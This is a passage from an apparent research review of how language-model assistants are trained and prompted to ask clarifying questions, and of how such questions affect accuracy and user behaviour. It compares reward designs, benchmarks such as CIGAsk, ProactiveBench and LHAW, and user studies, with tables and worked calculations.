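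The jump in accuracy may also have causes other than better questions. On complete medical exam questions, where the model had nothing to ask, its accuracy rose from 65% to 94% after training, above GPT-4.1's 92%. Practice in asking can't teach a small model that much medicine, so the training data may have overlapped with the test, or the judge may have been lenient. The maths results are more convincing because accuracy on complete problems barely changed, from 76% to 78%, while accuracy on problems with missing details rose from 42% to 73%. Removing details lowered accuracy by 34 points before training and by only 5 afterwards.

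In this part of the training, every request lacks something, and answering early loses points even if the answer is right. The model is therefore never rewarded for recognizing that a request is complete. On a separate set of clear tasks, it answered 62.5% directly, down from 100% before training. The published percentages fit a sample of only eight clear tasks, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

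### Rewarding the timing and the content separately

CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues propose, has one reward for asking at the right time and another for asking a useful question. The total for a conversation with one question is

reward = F + 0.3 × G + B.

F measures how well the final answer matches the right one, from 0 to 1. G is the counterfactual information gain, which compares the conversation with an imaginary version where the user's reply is missing:

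G = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without the reply).

A frozen copy of the model calculates both probabilities, and the method limits G to between −0.5 and 2. If the model asks several questions, each gets its own G. B depends on whether the dataset labels the request ambiguous or clear:

| Label | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
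| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

In the paper's main example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", a past loss that the company can set against future tax. The table has figures for 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, so the right answer is 73,260. CIGAsk asks which period the user means. The paper doesn't report the frozen model's probabilities, but suppose the model gives 73,260 a probability of 0.4 without the user's reply and 0.9 with it. Then G = log(0.9 / 0.4) ≈ 0.81, which adds 0.24 to the reward.

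A model without this training asks, "Could you provide more context?" The user replies that it's about the operating loss carryforward, which adds nothing, so G is about 0. The model then gives the wrong answer, 131,028.

| What the model does | F | 0.3 × G | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which period, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 1.54 |
| Guesses correctly without asking | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.70 |
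| Asks for more context, then answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Answers wrongly without asking | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 |

The totals show the order of preference but not the exact strength of each signal, because training rescales the credit for questions separately from the rest. Training also applies G directly to the question that earned it, so a useful question can get credit even if the model later misreads the table.

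The values of B imply an unusual choice of c, the burden of a question in the rule (s − p)(1 + L) > c. When the label is "clear", asking earns 0.3 less reward than answering, so c is 0.3. When the label is "ambiguous", asking earns 0.6 more, so c is −0.6. A negative c counts the question itself as a benefit to the user, even if nearly everyone means the same thing. The model is therefore learning to predict the label rather than to weigh the user's time against the risk of a mistake.

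*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes a more flexible approach, in which the assistant takes as input the penalties for different parts of the conversation and learns to use them to decide whether to guess, list several answers or ask. A developer could then raise the penalty for questions when a user is in a hurry, without retraining the model.

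### What each reward contributed

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC with GRPO and removed each new part of the reward in turn. The last column shows the average F, out of 100, for conversations in which the model asked something.

| Reward | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Answers after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 76.8 |
| Without G | 76.3% | 16.7% | 70.0 |
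| Without B | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.3 |
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 65.7 |

B made the model ask much more often, and G improved the answers that followed its questions. The model in the bottom row asked about fewer than one ambiguous request in ten, even though it lost nothing by asking and its training judged the final answer after the user had replied. It had started from an SFT model that never asked, and GRPO can reinforce questions only if the model sometimes asks them. So judging replies by their consequences may not be enough to overcome a firm habit of guessing, although this was a single training run.

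The full version also asked for clarification on about a quarter of the clear requests. Only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so in 100 typical requests it would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, and most of its questions would be needless by the dataset's labels. The same training produced a more selective model from Google's Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones.

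Freezing the model that calculates G matters too. When the model in training scored its own questions, the score for answers given after asking fell from 76.8 to 35.9. The simulated user has to be competent. The score was 76.8 with GPT-4o in that role and 53.6 with a small Qwen model. In only one of eight conversations checked did the small model's replies match what the user was supposed to want. When the assistant asked which expense the user meant, for instance, the small model named research and development instead of administrative expenses. A good question can then earn a low G because the simulated user answered it badly.

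Li and colleagues report that CIGAsk scores 68.6 on answers given after asking a question, compared with 62.0 for ACT using the same base model. But the ACT model was trained on 250 conversations, while CIGAsk's training set has about 15,000 examples, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

Li and colleagues also tested the PACIFIC-trained model on general trivia. It asked clarifying questions about 9.4% of the questions from Natural Questions, the collection of Google queries behind AmbigQA. They see this as welcome restraint. However, AmbigQA's workers found several answers for about half of the queries they examined, so the model may have missed most of the ambiguity outside financial tables.

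### Choosing to ask was easier than answering afterwards

Su and Healey measured answering separately from the choice to ask, while earlier work had mostly combined the two. This led them to conclude that answering is now the bottleneck. The table shows both measures for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, before and after SFT on PACIFIC.

| | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
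| Asked about ambiguous requests | 0.3% | 68% | 5% | 71% |
| Answered clear requests directly | 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Right after asking about an ambiguous request | 0% | 28% | 0% | 18% |
| Right after answering a clear request directly | 32% | 38% | 24% | 36% |

After SFT, better decisions about when to ask would have improved either model's accuracy only slightly. About 19% of the test requests were ambiguous. If the models had always decided correctly whether to ask but answered no better, Llama's overall accuracy would have risen from 34% to about 36%, and Qwen's from 31% to about 32%.

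Much of the problem is more basic than the difficulty of answering after a clarification, which Su and Healey emphasise. The last row shows that the models also got most clear requests wrong, so they often couldn't find or calculate the right figure even when there was nothing to clarify. The additional loss on ambiguous requests was about 10 points for Llama and 18 for Qwen, which includes questions about the wrong detail as well as misused replies.

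When accuracy after asking (s) is this low, a question may gain very little. Suppose an ambiguous request has two equally likely readings and the model reads the table as well as it does for clear requests. Qwen's guess would then be right about 18% of the time, half its 36% accuracy on clear requests. After asking, it was also right 18% of the time. When s equals the accuracy of guessing (p), a question wastes the user's time however high the stakes are. Llama would be right 19% of the time if it guessed and was right 28% of the time after asking, so at L = 0 a question would be worth asking only if its burden on the user were less than 0.09.

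So a developer who teaches such a model to ask more often without improving its answers could make it worse to use. Adding up to nine invented turns to each training conversation helped a little, raising Llama's accuracy after asking from 28% to about 35%.

Su and Healey's Qwen scored 18% after asking and CIGAsk's scored 76.8, but the difference doesn't directly measure progress. CIGAsk gives partial credit for overlapping words, and its simulated user answers any sensible question. The score also covers every request the model asked about. Most of those were probably clear, and the model might have answered the clear ones correctly without asking.

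Larger models have less trouble with this step. On Chen and colleagues' database task, Gemini 1.5 Pro with a few examples in its prompt wrote a correct query after 75% of its clarifications, compared with 53% for the best ACT model. But Gemini chose correctly between asking and answering only 72% of the time, while the ACT model almost always did. For a strong chat assistant, s may already be high enough, and learning when to ask may be the harder part.

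### How the methods compare

| Method | When to ask | What to ask | How to answer afterwards | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Alexpaca | No | Yes | No | None |
| Proactive information gathering | No | Yes | No, GPT-4o writes the document | Three people compared outputs |
| ACT | Yes, from labels | Partly | Yes | None |
| AskBench training | No, it always rewards asking first | Yes, from a checklist | Yes | None |
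| CIGAsk | Yes, from labels | Yes | Yes | None |

ACT and CIGAsk are the only methods here that train a model on both ambiguous and clear requests, and both need requests that have been labelled in advance. Ordinary chat requests don't have these labels. Li and colleagues suggest estimating the labels from how much a model's answers vary, but answers also vary when a model lacks the facts.

In the published tests, nobody outside the research teams talked with any of these trained models. CollabLLM was tested with outside users. Suh and colleagues later found that an assistant's large gains with a role-playing simulator could nearly disappear with real people. The methods in the table depend on similar simulated users, who know which year they mean and say so when asked, so s could be lower with real users.

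## Why do assistants trained or told to ask end up asking too often?

An assistant that has learned to ask usually asks some questions it shouldn't. CollabLLM, for example, asked about 28% of the clear questions in its test on short texts, nearly three times the rate of the model it started from. Over-asking means asking when a direct answer would have served the user better. By the earlier rule, this happens when

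(s − p)(1 + L) < c,

where p and s are the chances of a right answer before and after the user's reply, L is the harm of a wrong answer and c is the trouble of answering the question.

### Four kinds of needless question

With most needless questions, the user's reply hardly improves the answer, so s is about the same as p. One reason is that the request was already clear. For example, "convert 5 US gallons to litres" already specifies which gallon to use.

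The user may also have given the information already. *Asking What Matters* (2026) had GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano write clarifying questions about 500 descriptions of software problems that lacked some detail. GPT-5 then compared each question with the incomplete description and the complete original. It labelled a question "redundant" if the incomplete version already contained the information, "answerable" if only the complete version did, and "unanswerable" if neither did. Unanswerable questions can waste time too, since the assistant learns nothing when the user can't answer.

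Some questions ask for details that make no difference to the task. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help the agent choose a flight, whereas asking when the user has to arrive does. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) found many unhelpful questions in a simpler task, where a model has to work out which item a description refers to. Qwen-72B asked a question on 24% of the items, but only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task. It also didn't ask mainly when it was unsure, as its average confidence was 87% on the items it asked about and 91% overall.

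The last kind is asking again when the assistant already has what it needs. One user complained that "Proactive Base", the model that CollabLLM's developers had prompted to ask questions, did this.

A question can avoid all four faults and still not be worth asking. If it improves the answer only slightly but interrupts someone in the middle of other work, c may be larger than the gain.

### Telling a model to ask

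GPT-3.5 had asked few questions in the emotional-support conversations, so Shaikh and colleagues added an instruction based on the omissions they had found. They told the model to ask clarifying questions when necessary, continue the conversation with follow-up questions, and show empathy by acknowledging what the person had said.

| | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a follow-up | 10.8% | 42.3% | 27.9% |
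| Agreement on follow-ups (kappa) | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Turns with a clarification | 0% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Agreement on clarifications (kappa) | 0 | −0.02 | 0.48 |

The kappas in the last column are for pairs of professionals. Shaikh and colleagues call the new behaviour "overeager" because the model asked 50% more follow-ups than people did while its agreement with them remained poor. They conclude that prompting alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

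The rates and kappas together show roughly where the follow-ups fell. Before the instruction, GPT-3.5 asked one at about 18% of the points where the person had, and afterwards at about 64%. But turns in which it asked and the person hadn't also rose, from about 6% of all turns to 24%. The share of its follow-ups that matched a person's barely changed (47% before and 42% after). So the instruction made the model ask much more often without making it better at choosing when. A mismatch doesn't prove that a question was needless, though, because the professionals often disagreed with each other too.

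The negative kappa for clarifications is weak evidence that the model did worse than chance, though Shaikh and colleagues describe it as significantly worse. The model went from no clarifications to only about ten, and the kappa implies that none came where the person had clarified. If ten clarifications were placed at random, about 0.3 would match on average, so zero matches is a normal result.

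*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in models that take pictures as well as text. In one of its seven scenarios, the model has to name an object hidden behind some blocks. It can pick one of four names, say that it doesn't know, or ask the user to move the blocks. Each useful request brings a new picture, and after enough of them the object is in plain view. The 22 models rarely made such requests unprompted. When given a hint that moving the blocks might help, they made more requests and accuracy rose by about 8 points. But in 16% of cases they kept making requests until they reached the limit, even if the object had already become visible.

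In the main test, the models saw only the current picture. When De Min and colleagues also showed them the conversation so far, including their own earlier requests, requests rose from 0.5 to 1.8 per item and accuracy fell by 7 points. They attribute this to the models repeating what they had done before. A chat assistant normally sees the whole conversation, so one needless question could make another more likely.

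Another test suggests that some of these requests had little to do with the picture. De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests with irrelevant ones, such as "rewind the video" when the picture was a sketch. One model, LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna, then chose a request 49% of the time, up from 37%. It seems to have used requests as an alternative to "I don't know" rather than as a way to get information.

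### Paying for the question itself

De Min and colleagues also trained two small models to make requests, using GRPO on sketches and photographs. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and a valid request 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on the version. Each training example lasted one turn, so the model earned the reward before anyone saw whether the request had helped. The table shows averages over the seven scenarios.

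| Reward for a request | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: requests per item | LLaVA-NeXT Mistral: accuracy | LLaVA-NeXT Mistral: requests per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.0% | 0.4 | 4.5% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 37.4% | 0.9 | 40.4% | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 38.6% | 1.2 | 39.4% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 17.2% | 15.1 | 40.7% | 3.7 |

When a request earned the same reward as a right answer (1), Qwen made about 15 requests per item and its accuracy fell by more than half. Compared with a reward of 0.75, accuracy fell from 46% to 0% on sketches and from 55.6% to 6.8% on video tutorials (the paper's text gives 5.4%). It fell in all but two scenarios. On hidden objects it was low at both rewards (13.6% at 0.75 and 14.8% at 1), and on photographs it rose from 49.4% to 91.3%. For some of the photographs, the test removed the option to move the camera once there was nothing more to reveal, which would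 have pushed the model to answer.

LLaVA's average accuracy was marginally higher with equal rewards than with either lower reward, but it made more than three times as many requests. Equal rewards therefore don't always reduce accuracy, though both models made far more requests of the user.

A short calculation explains why. Suppose a question earns a, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, answering earns p on average, so the model does better by asking whenever

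a > p.

At a = 1, asking has a higher expected reward than answering unless the model is certain. Even if a picture is clear and the model is 99% sure of its answer, answering earns 0.99 on average, while asking earns 1.

GRPO trains this preference into the model. Suppose it samples eight replies to a clear picture: five right answers, one wrong answer and two requests. If each request earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.875. The right answers and the requests are both 0.125 above it, so training encourages them equally and discourages only the wrong answer. Because a request always earns 1 and an answer can be wrong, the model can drift towards requests. If each request earns 0.75, the average is about 0.81. The right answers are then 0.19 above it and the requests 0.06 below, so training favours answering.

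But lowering a doesn't teach the model which requests are unclear. The calculation includes only p, which may be low because the request was vague or because the model doesn't know the answer. The next table uses invented values for four requests, with a = 0.75, c = 0.1 and L = 0. Answering is worth p to the user and asking is worth s − c.

| Request | p | s | Value of asking | Better choice | What the reward favours |
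|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 US gallons in litres | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | Answer | Answer |
| 5 gallons in litres | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | Ask | Answer |
| A name shared by two equally famous people | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | Ask | Ask |
| A clear but obscure history question | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Answer | Ask |

The reward gets two of the four cases wrong. Raising a to 0.85 would fix the gallons case, but the model would still ask about the history question. No single value of a gets all four right, because a question's true value depends on s, which a fixed reward doesn't account for. CollabLLM's interactivity score has a similar weakness, since it can reward a question for making the assistant seem engaged.

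### Measuring both mistakes

A change that reduces needless questions may also remove useful ones, so a test needs to count both needless and missing questions for the same model. *LHAW* does this for agents working on tasks with a detail removed. The agents could ask questions of a simulated user who knew the full task. Another language model then read the trials in which an agent had asked something, and marked where the questions were needless and where the agent should have asked more.

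The number of trials matches one of the study's three task sets, in which agents use software tools. Each model tried each of the set's 100 tasks three times. The last column shows how many of those tasks the model solved at least once.

| Model | Trials with a question | Of those, over-asked | Of those, asked too little | Tasks solved without and with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 38% | 21% | 42, 74 |
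| Claude Opus 4.5 | 188 | 15% | 25% | 47, 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 22% | 25% | 39, 71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 12% | 27% | 46, 72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 132 | 8% | 31% | 44, 65 |

GPT-5.2 most often asked too much and least often asked too little, while Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite. The difference between them is larger than it looks, because the "too little" column leaves out trials where the model asked no questions, about 170 for Flash and 20 for GPT-5.2.

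Many of GPT-5.2's questions seem not to have helped. It asked about 480 questions and solved 32 more tasks than it had without the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also solved 32 more but asked only 186 questions. On the 20 tasks where agents could reliably infer the missing detail, GPT-5.2 solved 19 without the user and 17 with, though that difference could be chance.

On code repair, though, GPT-5.2's readiness to ask was useful. It asked in 81% of trials and solved 91% of the tasks, up from 69%. Sonnet asked in 11% of trials and did not improve, though it had started higher, at 79%. So a high rate of asking can be excessive for one kind of work and about right for another.

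The set-up also affects how often a model asks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three of these models in 100 sessions each on LHAW's simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In LHAW's own runs on office tasks, the figures were 87%, 79% and 32%. The order stayed the same, but a developer who measured only one set-up could easily misjudge whether a model needed more or less encouragement to ask.

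### What the remedies cost

Researchers have tried several ways to discourage needless questions, and each has a drawback.

| Remedy | Why it helps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Break ties in favour of answering | A question that changes nothing loses to an answer | A question that helps one user in a hundred still wins |
| Penalise every token | Longer conversations score less | A short question loses almost nothing |
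| Charge a price for each question | A question has to improve the answer by more than its price | Some useful questions stop being worth asking |
| Reward right answers more than questions | Answering wins when the model is confident | The model still asks about clear requests it finds hard |
| Train on clear requests too | The model meets cases in which it should answer | Someone has to know which requests are clear |
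| Credit only the improvement | A question earns nothing if the agent would have succeeded anyway | Training has to replay each conversation several times |

Token penalties tend to be too small to reflect the trouble a question causes the user. At CollabLLM's rates, a question and reply totaling 30 tokens reduce the score by 0.003 points in a writing task and 0.015 in a coding task, where success is worth 1. Most people would set a larger penalty for an interruption.

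In 2022, Kuhn and colleagues penalized needless questions more noticeably, multiplying the score by 0.8 when the model asked one. Their method, CLAM, has the model judge whether a question is ambiguous and ask for clarification only if it is. They tested it on 200 ambiguous trivia questions and 200 clear ones, and repeated the scoring with other multipliers.

| | No penalty | Multiplied by 0.8 | Multiplied by 0.5 |
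|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-3 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Always asks | 53.5 | 48.3 | 40.4 |
| CLAM | 54.8 | 54.4 | 53.9 |

Without a penalty for needless questions, a model that always asks scores almost as well as CLAM, which asks selectively, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have little reason to prefer CLAM. With the penalty, the gap widens, and the scores imply that CLAM asked needlessly on about 7 of the clear questions it got right, compared with about 105 for the model that always asks. Needless questions also occasionally hurt accuracy by leading the conversation off-topic.

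Even under the harshest penalty in the table, always asking scores higher than ordinary GPT-3, which almost never asks. This result depends on half of the questions being ambiguous. Kuhn and colleagues found that asking makes little difference to accuracy on clear questions. If it makes none, then with the 0.8 multiplier, always asking beats never asking only when more than about a fifth of the questions are ambiguous. A penalty that suits one mixture of requests can therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

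Adding clear requests to the training data helps only if asking about them scores lower than answering them. De Min and colleagues trained Qwen on both clear and unclear pictures, and it still asked constantly when asking earned as much as a right answer. Even a penalty doesn't always stop unnecessary questions. CIGAsk's Qwen model lost points for asking about clear requests and still asked about roughly a quarter of them.

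The most direct remedy is to credit a question only for the improvement it brings, because this estimates s − p instead of assuming a value for every question. Huang and colleagues run a simulated conversation several times from the same point, with the same hidden goal. In some runs the agent continues without restriction, and in others it first asks a particular question. The question's value is the average score of the runs that begin with it minus the average score of the unrestricted runs.

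Suppose the agent picks the right flight in three of four runs without asking anything, in three of four after asking about the airline, and in all four after asking about the arrival time. A reward based only on the outcome gives the airline question 0.75, even though asking it didn't improve the result. Subtracting the agent's success rate without questions reduces the reward to 0 for the airline question and 0.25 for the arrival time question.

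A second, smaller model learns to predict these differences. In use, the agent asks the most promising question only if the smaller model predicts a difference above zero. Huang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on IN3, which checks whether an agent asks about incomplete instructions and goes ahead with complete ones. The trained agent made the right choice 84% of the time, compared with 66% before training and 77% for SFT, the best alternative. Rewarding the agent for how much its questions revealed about the user gave 67%, almost no improvement. IN3's single score doesn't show whether the agent skipped fewer necessary questions, asked fewer needless ones, or both.

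The value of a question also changes as the agent improves. An agent that can't find the user's booking has to ask for the details, but once it learns to look them up, the same question wastes the user's time. Huang and colleagues therefore kept updating the predictions during training. When they stopped the updates early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

Training with this method depends on simulated users because a developer can't replay a real person's conversation several times with different questions. Huang and colleagues also tested the agent only on simulated users. A threshold of zero also allows questions that barely help, unless the task's score includes the inconvenience to the user.

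### One price for every user

Even an assistant that estimates s − p perfectly still needs to know c and L, which depend on the user and the task. In the gallon example, p was 0.8 and s was 1. Suppose four people ask for the conversion. Two are curious about a fish tank (L = 0) and two are measuring weedkiller (L = 4). In each pair, one person has time to spare (c = 0.1) and the other is in a hurry (c = 0.3). Before subtracting c, a question is worth 0.2 to each person asking about a fish tank and 1.0 to each person measuring weedkiller. The assistant should therefore ask everyone except the person in a hurry who is asking about a fish tank.

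A model that learned one fixed penalty for asking, regardless of the stakes, treats all four people alike. If the penalty is below 0.2, it questions all of them and annoys the hurried fish-keeper. If it is above 0.2, the model questions none of them, and three are worse off, including both people with weedkiller.

A developer can adjust how burdensome the assistant considers a question by telling it about the user. *LHAW* tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tool-use tasks. It measured the gain from asking as the increase in the average share of each task that the agent completed, compared with having no user to ask.

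| What the instructions said about the user | Questions in 300 trials | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

Sonnet asked more than twice as often when the user was waiting as when the user was busy, but the extra questions helped less and less. With no information about the user, it asked 62 more questions than with the busy user and scored 6.6 points higher, which over 300 trials is about 20 more tasks, or a third of a task per question. With the waiting user, it asked another 80 questions and gained another 2.3 points, or less than a tenth of a task per question. A gain that small could partly be chance. If it is real, those last 80 questions were worth asking at L = 0 only if the trouble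 of each one was less than a tenth of the value of a finished task. A waiting user might well accept so small a gain per question, but a busy executive wouldn't.

Sonnet also adapted somewhat to the task, asking 0.99 questions per trial when the missing detail was essential and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when agents could infer the detail and the user was busy. This is more encouraging than the GPT-3.5 result, where the instruction mostly made the model ask more everywhere. But people rarely begin a chat by saying how busy they are or what the consequences of a mistake would be, so an ordinary assistant has to guess these things too.

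## Do people want to be asked, and what do questions do to them?

If people would choose a clarifying question over an immediate answer after seeing where both lead, preference training measures their wishes badly because raters judge the replies too early. If they would still choose the immediate answer, the ratings are accurate, and an assistant that guesses is giving people what they want.

### Comparing both outcomes

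*Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024) came closest to testing this. People requested a short document, such as a letter asking parents to join the board of a school robotics club. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Gemini Pro then asked three questions. After the person replied, the model wrote one document using the replies and another from the original request alone, and the person compared them side by side.

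In 71 comparisons, people preferred the document that used their replies to questions 41 times, preferred the other one 25 times, and had no preference 5 times. Tix reports a p-value of 0.028, which matches a one-sided test that ignores the possibility that questions made the documents worse. A two-sided test gives about 0.06, so the evidence for this preference is only moderate.

The study also favoured asking in several ways. People had already answered the questions when they compared the documents, so the trouble of answering (c in the earlier rule) no longer affected their choice. Of the 89 requests people entered, 14 ended with the person leaving early, and some may have left because of the questions. Only the prompt for the document that used people's replies included an instruction to add "creative original insights". Even so, people preferred the document written without their replies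 in about a third of the comparisons.

In 36 cases, people revised one or both documents with further instructions. They then preferred the document that had started from their replies 18 times and the other 13 times. This sample is too small to show that the advantage shrank, but it would make sense if it did, because a correction can supply the same information as an answer to a question.

In the exit survey, 59% of participants disagreed that answering the questions was annoying, and 84% said they would answer an AI's questions if doing so led to better results. In an earlier pilot, people saw little value in questions about details they could easily have filled in themselves, such as their name.

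*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* tested whether people would rather answer a clarifying question and then get the answer that fits, or get a list of every answer at once. Three judges made this choice for each of 100 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. Most judges preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the list in 33, with no majority in the other 8. All three agreed on the clarifying question in 23 cases and on the list in 5, and those 5 ambiguous questions each had three readings or fewer.

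This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which a list was better for up to four answers. But in this test, each listed answer came with its own reworded question, which made the lists wordier than "18.9 litres for US gallons, 22.7 for imperial". The clarifying questions were short and offered options, such as "Which version: the 2002 film, the book, or the musical?" for a query about *Catch Me If You Can*. The comparison also assumed that the clarifying question would always lead to the right answer. The result therefore shows that many people dislike long lists, but not that they would rather answer a question than read one extra figure.

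### Good and poor questions in web search

In a large experiment on a search engine, Zamani et al. (2020) found that adding a clarifying question raised the click rate by over 48% compared with showing only candidate answers. People in their user studies also enjoyed the questions, partly because the search engine seemed more intelligent and gave them more confidence. This is a reason to be careful with ratings, since a question can make a system look more intelligent without improving its results.

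People are much more likely to answer a good clarifying question than a poor one. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people carry out web searches, some with clarifying questions above the results and some without. For a search about the city of Bellevue in Washington, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with a list of options. A poor one asked what the person wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. People clicked on an answer to 63% of the good questions and 26% of the poor ones.

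| Questions shown during the search | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Relevant results found | Time taken (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.9 | 67 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 2.2 | 69 |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 1.6 | 56 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 3.0 | 90 |

With good questions, people searched for about a third longer and found about 60% more relevant results. Poor questions lowered satisfaction by about as much as good ones raised it. If that pattern holds, an assistant whose questions are half good and half poor would satisfy people no more than one that never asks. However, the study covered only four search tasks. In this table, the researchers mark no difference between searches with and without questions as statistically significant.

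An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found worse results for middling questions. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) reported that both poor and middling questions did harm, and that people might do better with no questions than with either kind.

A poor question is probably more of a nuisance in a chat than in a search engine. According to *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), someone using a search engine can skip the question and go straight to the results. A chat assistant that asks before answering gives the user nothing else to look at.

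People are willing to answer quite a few questions if they can see a purpose. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) tested a system that finds products by asking about them, and people answered 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 12% and 17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for.

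Wrong replies make questions less useful. If 15% of users in the gallon example gave the wrong reply, accuracy after asking would be 85%, only five points above the 80% for guessing. The gain from asking would fall from 0.2 to 0.05 for the curious fish-keeper, and it would fall from 1.0 to 0.25 for the person measuring weedkiller. People probably know which gallon they mean better than they know product features, so the real drop should be smaller.

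### When people accept questions

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied people asking an AI about their own health. In a first round of interviews, ten people tried one version that answered immediately and then asked questions, and another that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight preferred the version that asked first. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor, and another was relieved not to have to work out how much information to give.

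The next version gave long answers with questions at the end or in the middle, and only one of ten people answered the questions directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Yet people said they liked the long, comprehensive answers. People ignored the questions partly because of where they appeared, but a developer who saw only that they were ignored might conclude that these users didn't want any.

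The researchers then separated the two, putting the questions in the main column and the best answer so far beside them. In a randomised trial, 130 people used both this version and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash for at least three minutes each. The new version's first reply included a specific clarifying question 88% of the time, compared with 8% for Gemini. Conversations about symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the new version and 3.3 with Gemini.

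When people compared the two directly, they rated the version that asked questions as more helpful and better tailored to their situation. But they didn't clearly favor either one for efficiency, ease of use or use on a future topic. The paper's introduction lists efficiency among the things people preferred, but that is true only of the ratings they gave each AI separately. Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the new layout. The trial measured people's impressions, not whether the health information was correct.

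These results make it unlikely that people just want an immediate answer. People seem to accept questions when the subject is personal, the questions are specific and the benefit is easy to see. Someone asking for a one-line conversion may feel differently, and none of these studies compared asking with simply guessing for requests like that.

### People check less after being asked

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng and colleagues tested how questions affect what people do with the answer. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or renting an apartment. Half the participants got the assistant's reply straight away, and the other half answered two questions first.

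Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference that the request left open. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be in place within a week, but the user might want to install it themselves or pay someone to do it. The assistant asked about the preference in two of the three parts.

The researchers wrote the possible paragraphs of each reply in advance, with help from language models, so that they could plant faults. Each participant saw one reply that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. The faulty paragraphs still followed any preference the participant had given. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might get a plan for doing so, but with a mounting bracket that took two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the fault just by comparing the reply with the requirements, which stayed on the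 screen. They then accepted the reply unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed.

| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted the reply unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
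| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All the differences in the table were statistically significant, but ratings of general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly. So people seem to have felt that this task needed less checking, not that the assistant was more reliable overall.

The questions made people more willing to accept any reply, whether correct or faulty. People told the two apart about equally well with or without questions. The acceptance rate for correct replies was 22 percentage points higher than for faulty ones without questions, and 24 points higher with them.

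Whether that does harm depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the experiment, two in three replies were faulty. If only one in ten were faulty and people's acceptance rates stayed the same, asking questions before 100 replies would lead them to accept about 13.5 more correct replies and 1.3 more faulty ones. Asking would then do more harm than good only if accepting a faulty reply was at least ten times as bad as reworking a correct one. That is unlikely for earbuds but quite possible for a medicine or a contract. People might also check even less when faults are rare, which would weaken the case for asking.

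Answering questions made people more likely to accept faulty replies, but nearly all of the increase was for faults in parts they had been asked about. They accepted 60% of replies with a fault in one of those parts and 43% of replies with a fault elsewhere. People who had answered no questions accepted 39% of faulty replies. Those who had answered questions also named the fault less often when it was in a part they had been asked about (23% of the time, compared with 37% elsewhere).

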